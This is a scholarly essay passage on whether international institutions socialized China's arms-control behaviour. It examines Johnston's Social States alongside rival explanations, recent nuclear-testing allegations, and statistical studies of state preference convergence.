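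Johnston attributes China's signature to social influence. In his account, Chinese negotiators looked for compromises to escape condemnation and protect China's image as a responsible great power. Non-Western states' criticism of the tests mattered especially, because China presented itself as a member of the developing world. Sha's interview with Heilmann supports this point. Sha described China as sandwiched between the nuclear powers and developing countries that regarded all five of them as "bad guys", and said that Chinese diplomats tried to prove they were better than the other four. The vote in the General Assembly shows that few other states would have sided with a country that refused to sign.

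The test ban treaty worked against the army, which wanted to complete its nuclear programme. China had conducted 45 tests and the United States more than 1,000, so a ban stopped China's designers at a much earlier stage. They also had less experience with the computer simulations that can partly replace tests. In *Prospects for Chinese Nuclear Force Modernization*, an article from around the time of the talks (published online in 2009), Johnston estimated that China had the technical capacity to make its nuclear forces two to three times larger. He listed arms control commitments among four factors that would decide whether it did so. If he was right, the treaty ruled out something China could otherwise have done.

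Two facts make China's sacrifice in giving up nuclear testing smaller, though still real. China kept testing until weeks before the treaty opened for signature, which gave its designers time to finish work they considered urgent, and it had not ratified the treaty by 2000. Its testing moratorium nevertheless held through the end of that year, although the treaty had not taken effect and no inspector could yet enforce it.

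In Johnston's account, Chinese leaders signed the test ban because they disliked being seen as the state that had blocked it. He does not claim that they had changed their minds about testing, and he thinks they could sign while still believing that more tests would have made China stronger.

### Landmines, and two refusals

The amended landmine protocol is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or harm civilians indiscriminately. In May 1996, governments agreed that every anti-personnel mine must contain enough metal for an ordinary detector to find it, and that mines scattered from aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves after a set period. These rules were awkward for China, whose common Type 72 mine was almost entirely plastic.

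Johnston again infers social influence, and again finds that the diplomats cared about China's reputation while the army stood to lose. The new standards threatened the army's income from selling mines abroad, as well as its existing stocks. But the protocol let states postpone the most demanding changes for up to nine years, and China chose to do so when it ratified. The landmine case is therefore weaker evidence than the test ban that China was willing to give something up immediately for approval.

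Johnston also examines cases in which criticism failed. China refused to sign the Ottawa Convention of 1997, which banned anti-personnel mines altogether, and it largely resisted foreign criticism of its human rights record. If the desire for approval led China to accept the test ban, the theory has to explain why it did not change China's position on landmines and human rights.

Ambrosetti, who finds this discussion among the most illuminating in the book, concludes from it that the Ottawa campaign suffered because governments negotiated the treaty outside the established forums and non-governmental organizations pressed moral demands in public. China's diplomats were used to pressure from other diplomats, in a setting whose rules they accepted. This explanation fits the theory of social influence, in which influence depends on an audience the target identifies with. It would be more convincing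 if Johnston could say in advance which critics a government will listen to. Otherwise it is easy to conclude afterwards that an audience did not matter because the government ignored it.

### Learning to talk about "mutual security"

The ASEAN Regional Forum is Johnston's main case of persuasion. The forum's central idea was common security, which holds that states become safer by reassuring one another and being open about their forces, and that no state can make itself safe by frightening its neighbours. This contradicted what Chinese officials had been saying. Johnston found that before China joined in 1994, both public and internal Chinese writing treated dealings between the great powers as the real basis of stability. Chinese writers expected the United States or Japan to dominate any regional body, and feared it would take up disputes in which China had the advantage when dealing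 with a smaller neighbour one-on-one.

The language then changed in stages. At the Forum's first meeting, Qian Qichen spoke in traditional terms about sovereignty, peaceful coexistence and using force only for defence. In November 1996 Shi Chunlai, a former ambassador to India, and a co-author used the phrase "common security" in a paper for a workshop in Paris, although they also insisted on the old principles of sovereignty. Two months later, Chinese participants at a seminar in Canada tried out their own phrase, "mutual security". One explained that "for you to be secure, your neighbor had to be secure".

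By November 1997 the phrase was in an official Chinese paper for the Forum, which called this kind of security a "win-win" arrangement. Qian endorsed it the following month. Soon afterwards a China Radio International broadcast attacked the maxim that those who want peace must prepare for war. In 1998 the foreign ministry commissioned a study from a specialist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. He argued that military power alone could not solve many of China's security problems, and that China's behaviour was one reason its neighbours worried about its rise.

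Officials who used the new phrase often gave as an example the five-power border agreement of April 1996, which limited military exercises near the borders and provided for observers, much as earlier European agreements had done. It grew out of talks in the early 1990s, when Soviet negotiators introduced European terms that their Chinese counterparts did not at first understand. Chinese officials had earlier rejected the European experience as unsuitable for Asia, so holding up such an agreement as a model for the region was a more specific commitment than praising cooperation.

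China's conduct in the Forum changed as well. In 1994 its objections helped defeat proposals for official work between the annual meetings. A year later it accepted the idea, after objecting to the name "working groups" and to an open-ended mandate, and in 1996 it offered to co-chair one of the new groups with the Philippines. It let the Forum discuss the South China Sea in 1995, months after building a small naval post on the disputed Mischief Reef. It did not block statements in 1995 and 1996 that indirectly criticized its nuclear tests. In 1998 it published a defence white paper more detailed than its earlier paper on arms control.

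Johnston argues that these steps took away some of China's freedom of action. Chinese officials had maintained that a weaker state should reveal less about its forces than a stronger one, so they gave up something they valued each time they exchanged information. In 1995 China said it would settle South China Sea disputes under the UN law of the sea, which would probably require it to concede some of its claims to Vietnam. Johnston also expects the new language itself to become a constraint, since unilateral acts look worse when a government has publicly praised mutual security.

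His evidence of persuasion mainly concerns the officials who handled the Forum. The foreign ministry's Asia Department assigned it to a division of perhaps eight or ten overworked officers, about two of whom prepared for the meetings. Foreign diplomats told him that these officers arrived stiff and watchful, and became more relaxed and flexible with experience. More than one diplomat thought the officers wanted to tie China into regional institutions gradually, so that its future leaders would be bound by them.

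Some of the Chinese diplomats' reported behaviour suggests that they were not only following instructions. A senior Canadian official said that they apparently did not report home when others proposed the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe as a model. The Conference dealt with human rights, and mentioning it could have weakened support for the Forum in Beijing. Other Canadian diplomats said that the Chinese diplomats sometimes helped foreign governments word their proposals so that Beijing would accept them. When the group on confidence-building met in Beijing in March 1997, with many army observers in the room, the Chinese diplomats stuck to a Chinese proposal that they had earlier hinted they might drop.

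These stories suggest that the officers had acquired a stake in the Forum and were protecting it from colleagues at home. The stories are second-hand, and Johnston himself calls the evidence anecdotal and indirect. The officers' stake may also have come from having jobs that depended on the Forum. The ministry created a separate division for the Forum in January 1998, and an interviewee implied that the Asia Department was by then defending its territory against the arms control department.

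Johnston describes the case as both a favourable test of persuasion, because the Forum was small, informal and deliberative, and an unfavourable one, because China's outlook was about as hostile to the Forum's ideas as any state's. A positive result is therefore surprising given China's outlook, but it provides much less evidence about whether persuasion would work in a larger body that inspects its members.

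Johnston limits his claims. He says that the Chinese leadership had not rejected realpolitik, and that its talk of mutual security still contained older ideas about sovereignty. China still kept Taiwan and its own territorial disputes out of the Forum's plans for mediation, and some of its proposals, such as an end to surveillance of other members, plainly served its own interests. He does not attribute the change over the South China Sea to persuasion alone, because he thinks China's image among the ASEAN countries played a critical part. He also distinguishes the claim that some officials were persuaded from the claim that they changed Chinese policy. He leaves the contest between these officials and the rest of the government largely unexplained, because he did not know enough about how Beijing made decisions.

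## Was the change in China socialization, and did it last?

A sceptic can accept the chronology of China's record up to 2000 and still attribute it mainly to causes other than institutions. The Soviet Union had collapsed, Washington was offering rewards and threatening sanctions, and China's weapons designers had just rushed through a series of tests. Johnston himself once favoured this kind of explanation.

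### Johnston's earlier verdict

In "Learning Versus Adaptation", published in *The China Journal* in January 1996, Johnston asked why Chinese arms control policy had changed. Officials might have learned, revising their basic beliefs about what makes a country secure, or merely adapted, changing policy without revising those beliefs. He mainly favored adaptation. China had joined talks and treaties that required it to give up little, and had held back from agreements that would have limited its own forces. He saw signs of new thinking among the arms control specialists but little evidence that it was guiding policy.

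The article appeared eight months before China signed the test ban, when the ASEAN Regional Forum was eighteen months old. It predated China's most burdensome commitment and most of its talk of mutual security, both of which *Social States* could take into account.

The book also moved beyond the choice between learning and adaptation, which has no obvious place for a government that gives up something valuable to win approval without changing its beliefs. Johnston called this social influence, and used "persuasion" only for the small group of officials who handled the Forum. The two works are similar in that the leadership's basic view of security hardly changes in either. The book adds that leaders wanted status, which institutions could give or withhold, for its own sake, and that some officials below them did change their minds.

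### A safer world, or a lonelier one

One form of the adaptation argument starts from the end of the Cold War. A state with fewer enemies needs fewer weapons and can accept more treaties. This explains the 1996 border agreement with China's former Soviet neighbours well. It may also explain why Chinese leaders could consider limits on their forces in the 1990s that they would have dismissed in the 1970s.

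The dates fit less well elsewhere. By the end of 1984, while the Cold War was still on, China had joined the Geneva talks, the IAEA and the Biological Weapons Convention. By the mid-1990s its leaders did not feel safe from the United States. According to Medeiros (2002), in *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes*, they had expected American influence to decline, were surprised by American strength after the Gulf War, and began to suspect that Washington wanted to contain them. In March 1996 the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups towards Taiwan, and six months later China signed the test ban.

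Johnston can therefore reply that a government following realpolitik should have become less willing to limit its weapons, since its most powerful rival no longer had to contend with the Soviet Union. This reply works for the test ban but is weaker for the Forum, because a China worried about encirclement had a clear interest in calming its neighbours.

China's isolation may explain the change better than its safety does. Gill and Medeiros, in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, observe that much of China's more constructive conduct came during the diplomatic offensive it launched after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Beijing wanted to repair its image and take a larger part in the world economy. This helps explain why it joined the NPT in 1992 and why it cared so much about its reputation in that decade.

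Johnston can accept all of this, because social influence should work on leaders who have just been ostracized. It is unclear whether they wanted acceptance for itself or for the trade and investment that came with it. They probably wanted both, and we can't separate the two motives using the interviews and public statements.

### What American pressure bought

Medeiros offers the best-documented rival explanation. He argued that US policy best explains the changes in China's nuclear and missile exports between 1980 and 2001. He drew on more than 40 interviews with Chinese officials and scholars and more than 30 on the American side. The United States could offer technology, nuclear power agreements and warmer relations, and it could impose sanctions, which it did six times over exports related to weapons of mass destruction. According to Medeiros, the results depended on whether China's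 leaders accepted the rule in question, whether their bureaucracy could enforce it, and how much they valued relations with the United States compared with those with Pakistan or Iran.

China's nuclear trade with Iran is an example of this method. A 1985 U.S.-China nuclear cooperation agreement had never taken effect, and President Clinton could activate it only by certifying to Congress that China was not spreading nuclear weapons technology. As Gill and Medeiros recount, China gave the United States a confidential written assurance at the October 1997 summit that it would provide no new nuclear assistance to Iran. It abandoned plans for a plant that would have made uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in uranium enrichment, and dropped the sale of two power reactors.

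No treaty required China to stop the reactor sale to Iran. The NPT permits peaceful nuclear trade with a member in good standing, and the IAEA had found Iran to be one. The pressure on China came almost entirely from the United States, not from many states shaming it. Several Chinese officials said that their leaders acted mainly to improve relations with the United States, and that China's nuclear industry, which could already buy from Russia, France and Canada, had not pushed hard for the 1985 agreement. Chinese officials called the reactor sale "suspended", while Washington called it halted. A bargain explains all of this better than persuasion or a wish for general approval.

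Medeiros acknowledges limits to this explanation. He finds no US policy influence on China's decisions to join the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention, but he credits Washington with speeding up China's entry into the IAEA and the Zangger Committee, a group of states that coordinates nuclear export controls. He also concludes that multilateral talks did the most to create China's community of arms control specialists, and that American contacts played a secondary part. This supports Johnston's account, which traces the same community to Geneva.

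Medeiros and Johnston are largely explaining different things. Medeiros studied what China sold to other countries, while Johnston concentrated on limits to China's own weapons and on its conduct in a security forum. Johnston does not count a decision as persuasion if payments or threats played a part in it, so the export pledges could not have served as his evidence. He argues that no comparable payment or threat led China to sign the test ban.

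Japan's behaviour complicates that claim. According to Gill and Medeiros, Tokyo suspended its grant aid after the Chinese test of May 1995, and in August it froze grants for the rest of the year. Some analysts thought China called off a test planned for that autumn to avoid losing more. After the last test, in July 1996, Japan considered extending the ban to its soft loans, which made up most of its official funding for China, but took no action. Once China had announced its moratorium and signed the treaty, the two governments began negotiating loans of about $5.3 billion, and Japan moved to restore the grants in March 1997.

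China thus had a financial reason to stop testing. But it conducted two more tests in 1996, after Japan had frozen the grants, so the penalty was too small to end the programme early. Japanese money probably made the decision easier to defend in Beijing, but a few years of grants are unlikely to have been enough to persuade China to sign the treaty.

### Finishing the tests first

Perhaps China signed the treaty because it had finished its nuclear testing. Gill and Medeiros count six tests in the 25 months to July 1996, more than double China's average rate. Only a burst in the late 1970s was comparably fast. China had never before tested in July or August, which suggests some urgency, and its opening demands in the negotiations helped it by using up time. In June 1996 it announced it would stop after one more test, and it then dropped its main objections to the treaty.

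China may also have given up less by stopping nuclear tests in 1996 than foreigners assumed. In 1999 a committee of the US House of Representatives accused China of stealing American warhead designs. China's State Council replied that Chinese scientists had mastered the neutron bomb and the miniaturization of warheads by themselves in the 1970s and 1980s. The State Council had a strong reason to exaggerate, since it was answering a charge of theft, but if its claim was true, China gave up too little in 1996 to support Johnston's argument.

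The test series explains well when China signed and why it suddenly became more flexible, but it does not explain the argument inside the government. People in the army and the weapons laboratories said China was "not technically ready", and they worried that American missile defences would widen the gap between the two arsenals. They would probably not have objected if the tests had given them everything they wanted. The leadership let them hurry through the tests and then overruled them. Johnston's argument depends only on the overruling, because he claims that leaders signed while still thinking further tests would have been useful.

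The date of China's decision to sign is a more serious problem for Johnston. Top Chinese officials said from the start of the talks that they wanted a treaty by the end of 1996. Gill and Medeiros infer that by 1993 or earlier the leadership had decided in principle to sign, perhaps expecting to continue testing for some years afterwards. If so, the criticism China faced in 1995 and 1996 cannot have produced the decision, though it might have produced the concessions. Leaders could have acted in 1993 to avoid shaming they foresaw, but anticipated shame leaves much less evidence than alarmed cables from a delegation. The case for social influence is therefore weaker on this chronology than it looks in Johnston's account.

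### Arguments inside the Chinese government

Gill and Medeiros compared the test ban and Iran with a third case, military transparency, and found a different mix of causes in each. Many governments pressed China over the test ban, including those of Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, which are near the test site. Protesters in those countries gathered outside Chinese embassies. When China announced its moratorium, it said the decision was partly a response to an appeal from non-nuclear states. Inside the government, the foreign ministry argued that China's image as a responsible power was at stake. It also argued that a treaty would help China's economy by making the world more peaceful, and would encourage the United States and Russia to disarm.

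The ministry won, but Gill and Medeiros stress that the public case for the decision rested on China's national interests, and they saw no sign that the leaders had become more internationalist. That counts against the leaders having been persuaded, but it is consistent with social influence if a good reputation counts as something leaders want.

The pattern on transparency is even closer to what Johnston describes. At its meeting in August 1995, the ASEAN Regional Forum encouraged members to submit statements of their defence policy. Many members had published defence white papers for years, and Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia had recently begun to issue similar documents. Three months later, China published a white paper on arms control. Foreign governments praised it more warmly than Chinese officials had expected, and many Chinese diplomats then called for a fuller one. China timed the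 second paper, in 1998, for the Forum's meeting in Manila.

The army led the drafting of the 1998 paper, which contained little that China had not already published. This could mean that the army was coming to accept transparency, or that it had learned to satisfy foreigners by disclosing very little. Gill and Medeiros find some support for both readings. China wanted foreign approval, but it cared more about the status of Taiwan. In the late 1990s it stopped filing its annual returns to the UN register of arms transfers because the United States had listed its sales to Taiwan there.

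Nancy Gallagher, an arms control specialist at the University of Maryland, doubts that socialization changed what China wanted. In *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019), she argues that Chinese strategists have long preferred declarations of intent, rules of behaviour and self-restraint, while Americans prefer numerical limits with detailed verification. In her view, progress came when Chinese leaders believed that the other nuclear powers were moving towards China's ideas. If she is right, Americans who expect China to adopt Washington's views will mistake stable Chinese preferences for backsliding.

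Gallagher's argument explains why China has kept its promise never to use nuclear weapons first, which it made in 1964, long before it held a seat in any institution that could have socialized it. Her argument fits less well with Chinese officials' turn towards "mutual security", which drew partly on European ideas. But those ideas reached them mostly through Soviet negotiators, Canadian diplomats and Southeast Asian hosts. Johnston can therefore agree with Gallagher that China did not learn to think like the United States and still maintain that some Chinese officials learned something from these contacts.

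### Has the testing moratorium held?

Thirty years after signing the test ban, China has not ratified it. Neither has the United States, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty is not in force, so inspectors cannot enforce it. The Strategist's *Powerful nuclear norms trump tinkering with treaties*, an opinion piece, blames the delay more on China's stubbornness than on India's refusal to sign.

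China and the United States both say they observe moratoria on tests with a nuclear yield, which is the energy released by a chain reaction. As of 2013, no signatory of the CTBT had conducted a test explosion since signing, according to *Embedding the CTBT in norms law and practice* (Johnson, 2013). China's last acknowledged test was in 1996, according to TWZ's *China secretly testing nuclear weapons and covering its tracks, U.S. alleges*.

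The US government now says that China conducted a later test. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament on 6 February 2026 that China had conducted an explosive test on 22 June 2020 and was preparing for tests with yields of hundreds of tons. He alleged that China had used decoupling, which means setting off a device in a large underground chamber so that it shakes the ground less.

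Later that month, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, cited a recording made at the Makanchi seismic station in Kazakhstan on the day of the alleged test, according to VCDNP (2026), a Vienna research centre. OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that he would not say how large the explosion was. The treaty bans any explosion with a nuclear yield, so the size does not affect whether China broke it.

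Deep Cuts' *Preserving the moratorium on explosive nuclear weapons tests* quotes China's foreign ministry calling the allegations "completely groundless". The ministry also accused Washington of looking for an excuse to resume its own testing. It had some reason to suspect this, because President Trump had announced the previous October that the United States would test on an equal basis with Russia and China. Eleven days after DiNanno's speech, *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), noted that no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the charge, though it fitted earlier speculation by outside experts.

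The two governments have since discussed the matter in private. *Trump-Xi Jinping, the nuclear dossier emerges* (Williams, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that American officials raised it on the sidelines of meetings in Geneva, New York and Casablanca. By early October, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) was reporting that the Trump administration wanted each country to let the other visit its nuclear sites. According to *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026), American scientists have also blown up a tunnel with conventional explosives to learn how a decoupled test would register on their instruments.

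If the charge is true, the concealment is quite good evidence that China still cared what others thought, but not that it had been persuaded. A state that obeys a rule for the sake of its reputation has a reason to break it where others cannot see, and DiNanno said that the Chinese army hid its tests because it knew they violated China's commitments. If the charge is false, China has kept an unenforceable promise for thirty years, which is impressive. However, the United States and Russia have not openly resumed explosive testing either, so China has never had to keep its promise while a rival gained from testing.

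### Export controls and the two supplier clubs

China's export controls have lasted better than its disarmament diplomacy. It issued nuclear export regulations in 1997, added rules for missile technology in 2002, and passed a general export control law in 2020. The offices and lists behind such controls can outlive the people who set them up, and governments can put them to new uses. Since 2023 China has required export licences for gallium, germanium and several rare earths, and has used its control over such materials as leverage in trade disputes.

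In 2004 China applied to join two informal groups of exporting states that decide by consensus. The Nuclear Suppliers Group coordinates controls on nuclear goods, and the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) does the same for missiles and their parts. The Nuclear Suppliers Group admitted China, but the MTCR did not. This is the closest China's record comes to a controlled comparison.

| | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Missile Technology Control Regime |
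|---|---|---|
| China's exports by about 2001 | Few, and under international safeguards | Continuing dual-use help to missile programmes in Pakistan and Iran |
| Chinese law before the 2004 decision | Nuclear export regulations of 1997 and 1998 | Missile export regulations and control list of 2002 |
| Decision in 2004 | Admitted | Not admitted |
| Dispute since then | Additional power reactors for Pakistan, which does not accept inspection of all its nuclear plants | US sanctions in 2023 and 2024 on Chinese suppliers to Pakistan's ballistic missile programme |

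The difference in the table between China's nuclear and missile conduct mostly reflects screening, because the suppliers admitted China where it had already changed. The table is therefore weak evidence that membership improved China's nuclear conduct and exclusion left its missile conduct uncorrected, as an advocate of early admission might conclude. As the first row shows, Medeiros found two years before either admission decision that China had accepted the rule against spreading nuclear weapons but not a similar rule for missiles. Chinese strategists did not think of missiles as special weapons, and the aerospace industry was larger than the nuclear industry and harder to control. Beijing also used its missile exports to put pressure on the United States over arms sales to Taiwan.

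In May 1996, China promised not to help nuclear plants outside international inspection. This was its most important nuclear promise, and it came eight years before the Nuclear Suppliers Group admitted China. China made the promise after the sale of ring magnets, a part for enrichment machines, to such a plant in Pakistan, and after the United States threatened sanctions.

China's nuclear trade with Pakistan remained in dispute after China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group forbids reactor sales to countries outside the NPT that do not open all their nuclear plants to inspection. China said that additional reactors at Chashma fell under an agreement it had made before it joined, but several members disputed this. China later supplied two larger reactors near Karachi. The IAEA inspects the reactors, which makes these sales an improvement on China's earlier sale of ring magnets.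 The group itself exempted India from the same rule in 2008 at American urging.

China's missile record since 2004 is poor, but China has not simply defied the rules. Gill and Medeiros explain that in the 1990s China had promised to follow the MTCR's 1987 guidelines but not the annex listing controlled components, so its companies could sell parts and machinery without technically breaking that promise. The 2002 regulations narrowed that gap considerably, and China did not repeal them when the MTCR turned it down for membership. A state can evidently adopt many of a regime's rules without being a member, perhaps in the hope of joining. The later sanctions suggest that China did not enforce its rules well, and nobody can know whether it would have enforced them any better if its officials had sat in the MTCR's meetings.

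### A larger arsenal and few talks

China's nuclear arsenal has grown faster since 2020 than at any time in the period Johnston studied. In its 2020 report, the US Defense Department put the stockpile in the low 200s of warheads. In its December 2025 report, it put the 2024 stockpile in the low 600s and expected more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. China does not publish its own numbers, so these are American estimates.

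The growth of China's arsenal breaks no treaty. China never accepted a numerical limit, and the test ban restricts the development of new designs but doesn't stop anyone from building more copies of an old one. In *Prospects for Chinese Nuclear Force Modernization*, Johnston had said that whether China expanded its forces would depend on its arms control commitments, doctrine and resources, and on American decisions. China's formal commitments have not changed since 2000, but the country has become far richer and the United States has built missile defences. Evidently, something other than the treaties China joined had kept its arsenal small.

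In 2019 Gallagher wrote that China had not yet undertaken a major nuclear build-up, and attributed this to a narrow view of what such weapons are for. China has since expanded its forces, and specialists disagree about why. The American Spectator's *The Arms Controllers Are Back* describes and attacks an argument by the scholars Fravel, Hiim and Trøan that China did so because it feared changes in American nuclear strategy. They think American restraint might encourage Chinese restraint, and the magazine replies that a similar hope failed with the Soviet Union. If fear is the reason, the build-up is adaptation, since China would be pursuing its old aim of being able to retaliate, which now takes more warheads. The build-up would still reflect poorly on mutual security, an idea that was supposed to make officials ask how their own weapons looked to others.

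Wu (2025), in *Keeping Pace with the Times*, traces this conduct to a Chinese tradition of arms control that developed because China was the weaker party. In that tradition, China protects its military modernization, puts new capabilities ahead of reassuring other states, and keeps a good deal secret. If Wu is right, Chinese diplomats learned to take part in arms control over twenty years in Geneva, but their government kept the aims it started with.

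China's position on nuclear talks has changed little since the early 1980s. It said then that it would consider joining disarmament negotiations once the superpowers had halved their arsenals, and by 1988, Gill and Medeiros note, it wanted "drastic" cuts first. Washington and Moscow made very large cuts after the Cold War, but China still declined to join. In February 2026 the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces expired, and the United States proposed talks among all three countries. China had already refused to take part "at this stage", according to Liberal.gr's *China denies US claims about secret nuclear tests*, a Greek report. In July 2024 it had suspended an earlier round of consultations with Washington over arms sales to Taiwan, the same grievance that had led it to abandon the UN register a quarter of a century earlier.

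In November 2025 China published a white paper on arms control, its first on the subject in twenty years. The paper repeats China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first and says that China keeps its forces at the minimum its security requires. It says the states with the largest arsenals have the main duty to disarm. It omits the 2005 paper's support for a Korean peninsula free of nuclear weapons. China still explains itself in a form that other governments recognize, a practice it began in 1995, but the document reveals about as little of its military capabilities as the early ones did.

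### Did engagement fail?

In 2018 Kurt Campbell and Ely Ratner, who had both worked on Asia policy in the Obama administration, argued in "The China Reckoning" (*Foreign Affairs*) that American governments of both parties had overestimated their power to shape China. Trade had not opened China's political system, American military strength had not discouraged its ambitions, and membership in international institutions had not attracted or bound it as strongly as officials expected. Campbell and Ratner wanted Washington to stop basing policy on hopes of transforming China, though they did not recommend isolating it.

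Johnston replied in a 2019 article in *The Washington Quarterly* on the "failures of the 'failure of engagement'". He argued that critics had misdescribed the aims of engagement. In his reading, officials had mostly sought cooperation on particular problems and had been cautious about promising a liberal or democratic China. He also rejected the idea of a single liberal order that China either accepts or challenges. In a companion article in *International Security*, he distinguished several orders, in fields such as trade, arms control and human rights, and found that China supported some far more than others.

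Johnston is right that a policy should be judged against its aims, but the aims were not always as modest as he suggests. In his 1997 speech to the Asia Society, Clinton promised cooperation on weapons exports, and he also predicted that investment and the internet would help to liberalize Chinese society. The policy could be called a partial success if its purpose was cooperation on weapons exports, but it would disappoint anyone who also expected liberalization.

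The dispute over arms control is narrower. Campbell and Ratner can point to the growth of China's arsenal and its refusal to negotiate, while Johnston can point to its treaty memberships, its export laws and three decades without an acknowledged nuclear test. Both lists are accurate, and the disagreement is mainly about what China would have done without engagement. An excluded China might have gone on selling unsafeguarded nuclear goods. It might equally have stopped, because American sanctions and its need for export markets would have pushed it to.

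### What one country's history can prove

One case can refute a sweeping claim, and China's record makes it hard to maintain that institutions change anyone's conduct only through rewards or threats. If the international system simply forced realpolitik on states, we would not expect Chinese diplomats to have begun protecting a regional forum from their own colleagues, or China to have accepted a test ban while it distrusted the United States.

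We cannot tell from China's case how often joining an institution changes what a state wants. China was an unusual newcomer. It had a permanent seat on the Security Council and a recognized right to keep nuclear weapons, so the institutions it joined threatened little of what it valued most. Its leaders were also trying to recover their standing after 1989. A smaller state has less to protect and less attention to gain. Social influence would not work on a government that enjoys being an outcast.

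China began joining institutions just as Deng Xiaoping's government was opening the economy and dropping Maoist ideas about war. The reforms that led China to apply might also have softened its later conduct, regardless of what happened in the meetings. Johnston addresses this problem as well as a single-country study can, by tracing particular officials and phrases through particular institutions, but he could not compare China with a similar country that reformed without joining.

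Later events could still help separate the explanations. If the United States resumed explosive testing, most of the world's disapproval would fall on Washington, and a Chinese government that had stopped testing only to protect its image could start again with fairly little damage to it. Chinese scientists would have good technical reasons to ask for new tests, since they have data from far fewer past tests than the Americans do. If China still refrained, that would be the best evidence yet that its aims, or at least its beliefs about what makes it secure, had changed.

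## Do members of the same institutions grow more alike?

No country similar to China stayed outside international institutions, so researchers use statistics to compare many other states over several decades. They test whether states that share institutions come to want more similar things than states that do not, after allowing for differences such as wealth and trade.

In the doctoral dissertation *Intergovernmental Organizations and the Determinants of Member State Interest Convergence*, Bondanella (2009) explains why case studies were not enough. Researchers who study only a few cases cannot easily separate the influence of ideas from that of material interests. They also have too few organizations to compare to tell which features of an organization matter. Most of the case studies were also about Europe.

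A statistical study of a hundred countries gives a wider view, but it cannot show whether an official's time on a committee in Geneva affected a decision in her capital. It also has to reduce what each government wants to a number.

### Measuring what a state wants

Nobody can observe a government's aims directly, so researchers infer them, usually from votes in the UN General Assembly. Nearly every government casts these votes publicly, and they cover many subjects every year. A common measure, the affinity index, compares the votes of two states.

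Suppose two states vote on ten resolutions. They vote the same way on six, one abstains while the other votes yes on two, and they take opposite sides on the last two. The index counts one point of distance for each resolution on which only one state abstains and two for each opposed vote, so this pair has 6 points out of a possible 20. It doubles that fraction and subtracts it from 1, which gives a score of 1 − 2 × 6/20 = 0.4. Scores range from −1 for states that always oppose each other to 1 for states that always vote together.

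Two governments' agreement score can change even when neither changes its position. Imagine two governments that always disagree about nuclear weapons and always agree about development. If the UN General Assembly takes five votes on each subject, they agree half the time. If it takes two nuclear votes and eight development votes the next year, they agree 80% of the time. Michael Bailey, Anton Strezhnev and Erik Voeten addressed this problem in "Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data" (2017) by using resolutions that return unchanged from year to year as fixed points. This let them place every state on a common scale and distinguish changes in the agenda from changes in states' positions.

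A better scale does not help if governments vote against their own views. Chelotti, Dasandi and Jankin (2021), in *Do intergovernmental organizations have a socialization effect on member state preferences?*, point out that donors use aid to influence votes and that many states vote in blocs. They interviewed ten representatives of European Union members at the UN and two officials of the EU's own delegation. The diplomats said that while the Assembly was in session, they met every morning to agree on a common vote. A German official recalled that the other members lobbied Cyprus, which wanted to abstain on a 2013 resolution about Georgia. If a government gives in to such pressure, the index shows it moving closer to its partners, although what it wants may not have changed.

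Chelotti and colleagues therefore used the speeches that each government gives every September in the General Assembly's General Debate. Governments speak on whatever subjects they like, and no resolution depends on what they say. The diplomats said that EU members do not coordinate these speeches, and one called them "the most sovereign thing" a country does at the UN.

Speeches can also be insincere, but they are still better than votes for this purpose because a government at least chooses its own words.

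### Pairs of states that share organizations

The best-known test of the socialization argument across many countries is Bearce and Bondanella's *Intergovernmental Organizations, Socialization, and Member-State Interest Convergence* (2007). They thought it made little sense to debate how socialization works before showing that it has an overall effect. They tested whether pairs of states that belonged to more of the same organizations later had more similar interests, as measured by the affinity index.

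They counted only shared membership in structured organizations, which have standing bodies, such as an executive or a bureaucracy, and formal procedures for making and carrying out decisions. Unstructured organizations do little more than hold meetings. If regular contact among officials changes what states want, structured organizations should have more effect because they provide more contact.

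Bearce and Bondanella found strong statistical support for convergence in worldwide and regional samples. Sharing unstructured organizations had no effect.

Bearce and Bondanella also used timing to test a rival explanation, that an institution might bring its members closer simply by giving them the same information. Governments should react to useful information fairly soon, while socialization should take years, because officials have to meet repeatedly and then win over their colleagues at home. They found a long-term effect, which they say short-term information cannot explain. This is better evidence against quick learning than against slow learning, because a ministry that needed a decade of shared reports to change its view of a risk would produce the same delay.

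The effect also weakened as the imbalance of power within a pair grew. Bearce and Bondanella connect this to research arguing that great powers often use international organizations to coerce others. The result fits poorly with the idea that the leading powers do most of the teaching, since it suggests that a small newcomer is more likely to converge with states of its own size. It also counts against the sceptical reading that powerful members were simply buying votes through these organizations, because we would then expect the most convergence in unequal pairs.

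"Strong statistical support" means that chance is an unlikely explanation, but the effect may still be small. A world of 190 states contains 17,955 pairs, and with that many observations each year even a slight tendency can pass a statistical test. The pairs are also not independent, because when one government changes how it votes, its scores with up to 189 others change.

A more serious doubt is that members may have learned to vote together without coming to want the same things. Organizations with an executive and a bureaucracy give officials more chances to talk, but they are also better at organizing a common vote, so coordination could also explain the contrast between structured and unstructured organizations. The delay does not rule this out, because habits of coordination also take years to develop.

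### More committees, more convergence?

Stacy Bondanella, who later published as Taninchev, then studied which features of an organization make its members more alike. In her dissertation, she predicted that members would converge more in organizations with more subsidiary bodies, such as committees, and in those that cover more issues, because both give officials from different states more chances to persuade one another. The findings supported her view that more interaction leads to more convergence.

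She also expected ideas to spread more easily between similar states. Interaction did lead pairs with a common culture to converge more, but it led pairs with similar types of government to converge less. Perhaps such governments start out closer together and so have less room to converge. The result for government type doesn't support the idea that interaction produces convergence only among democracies.

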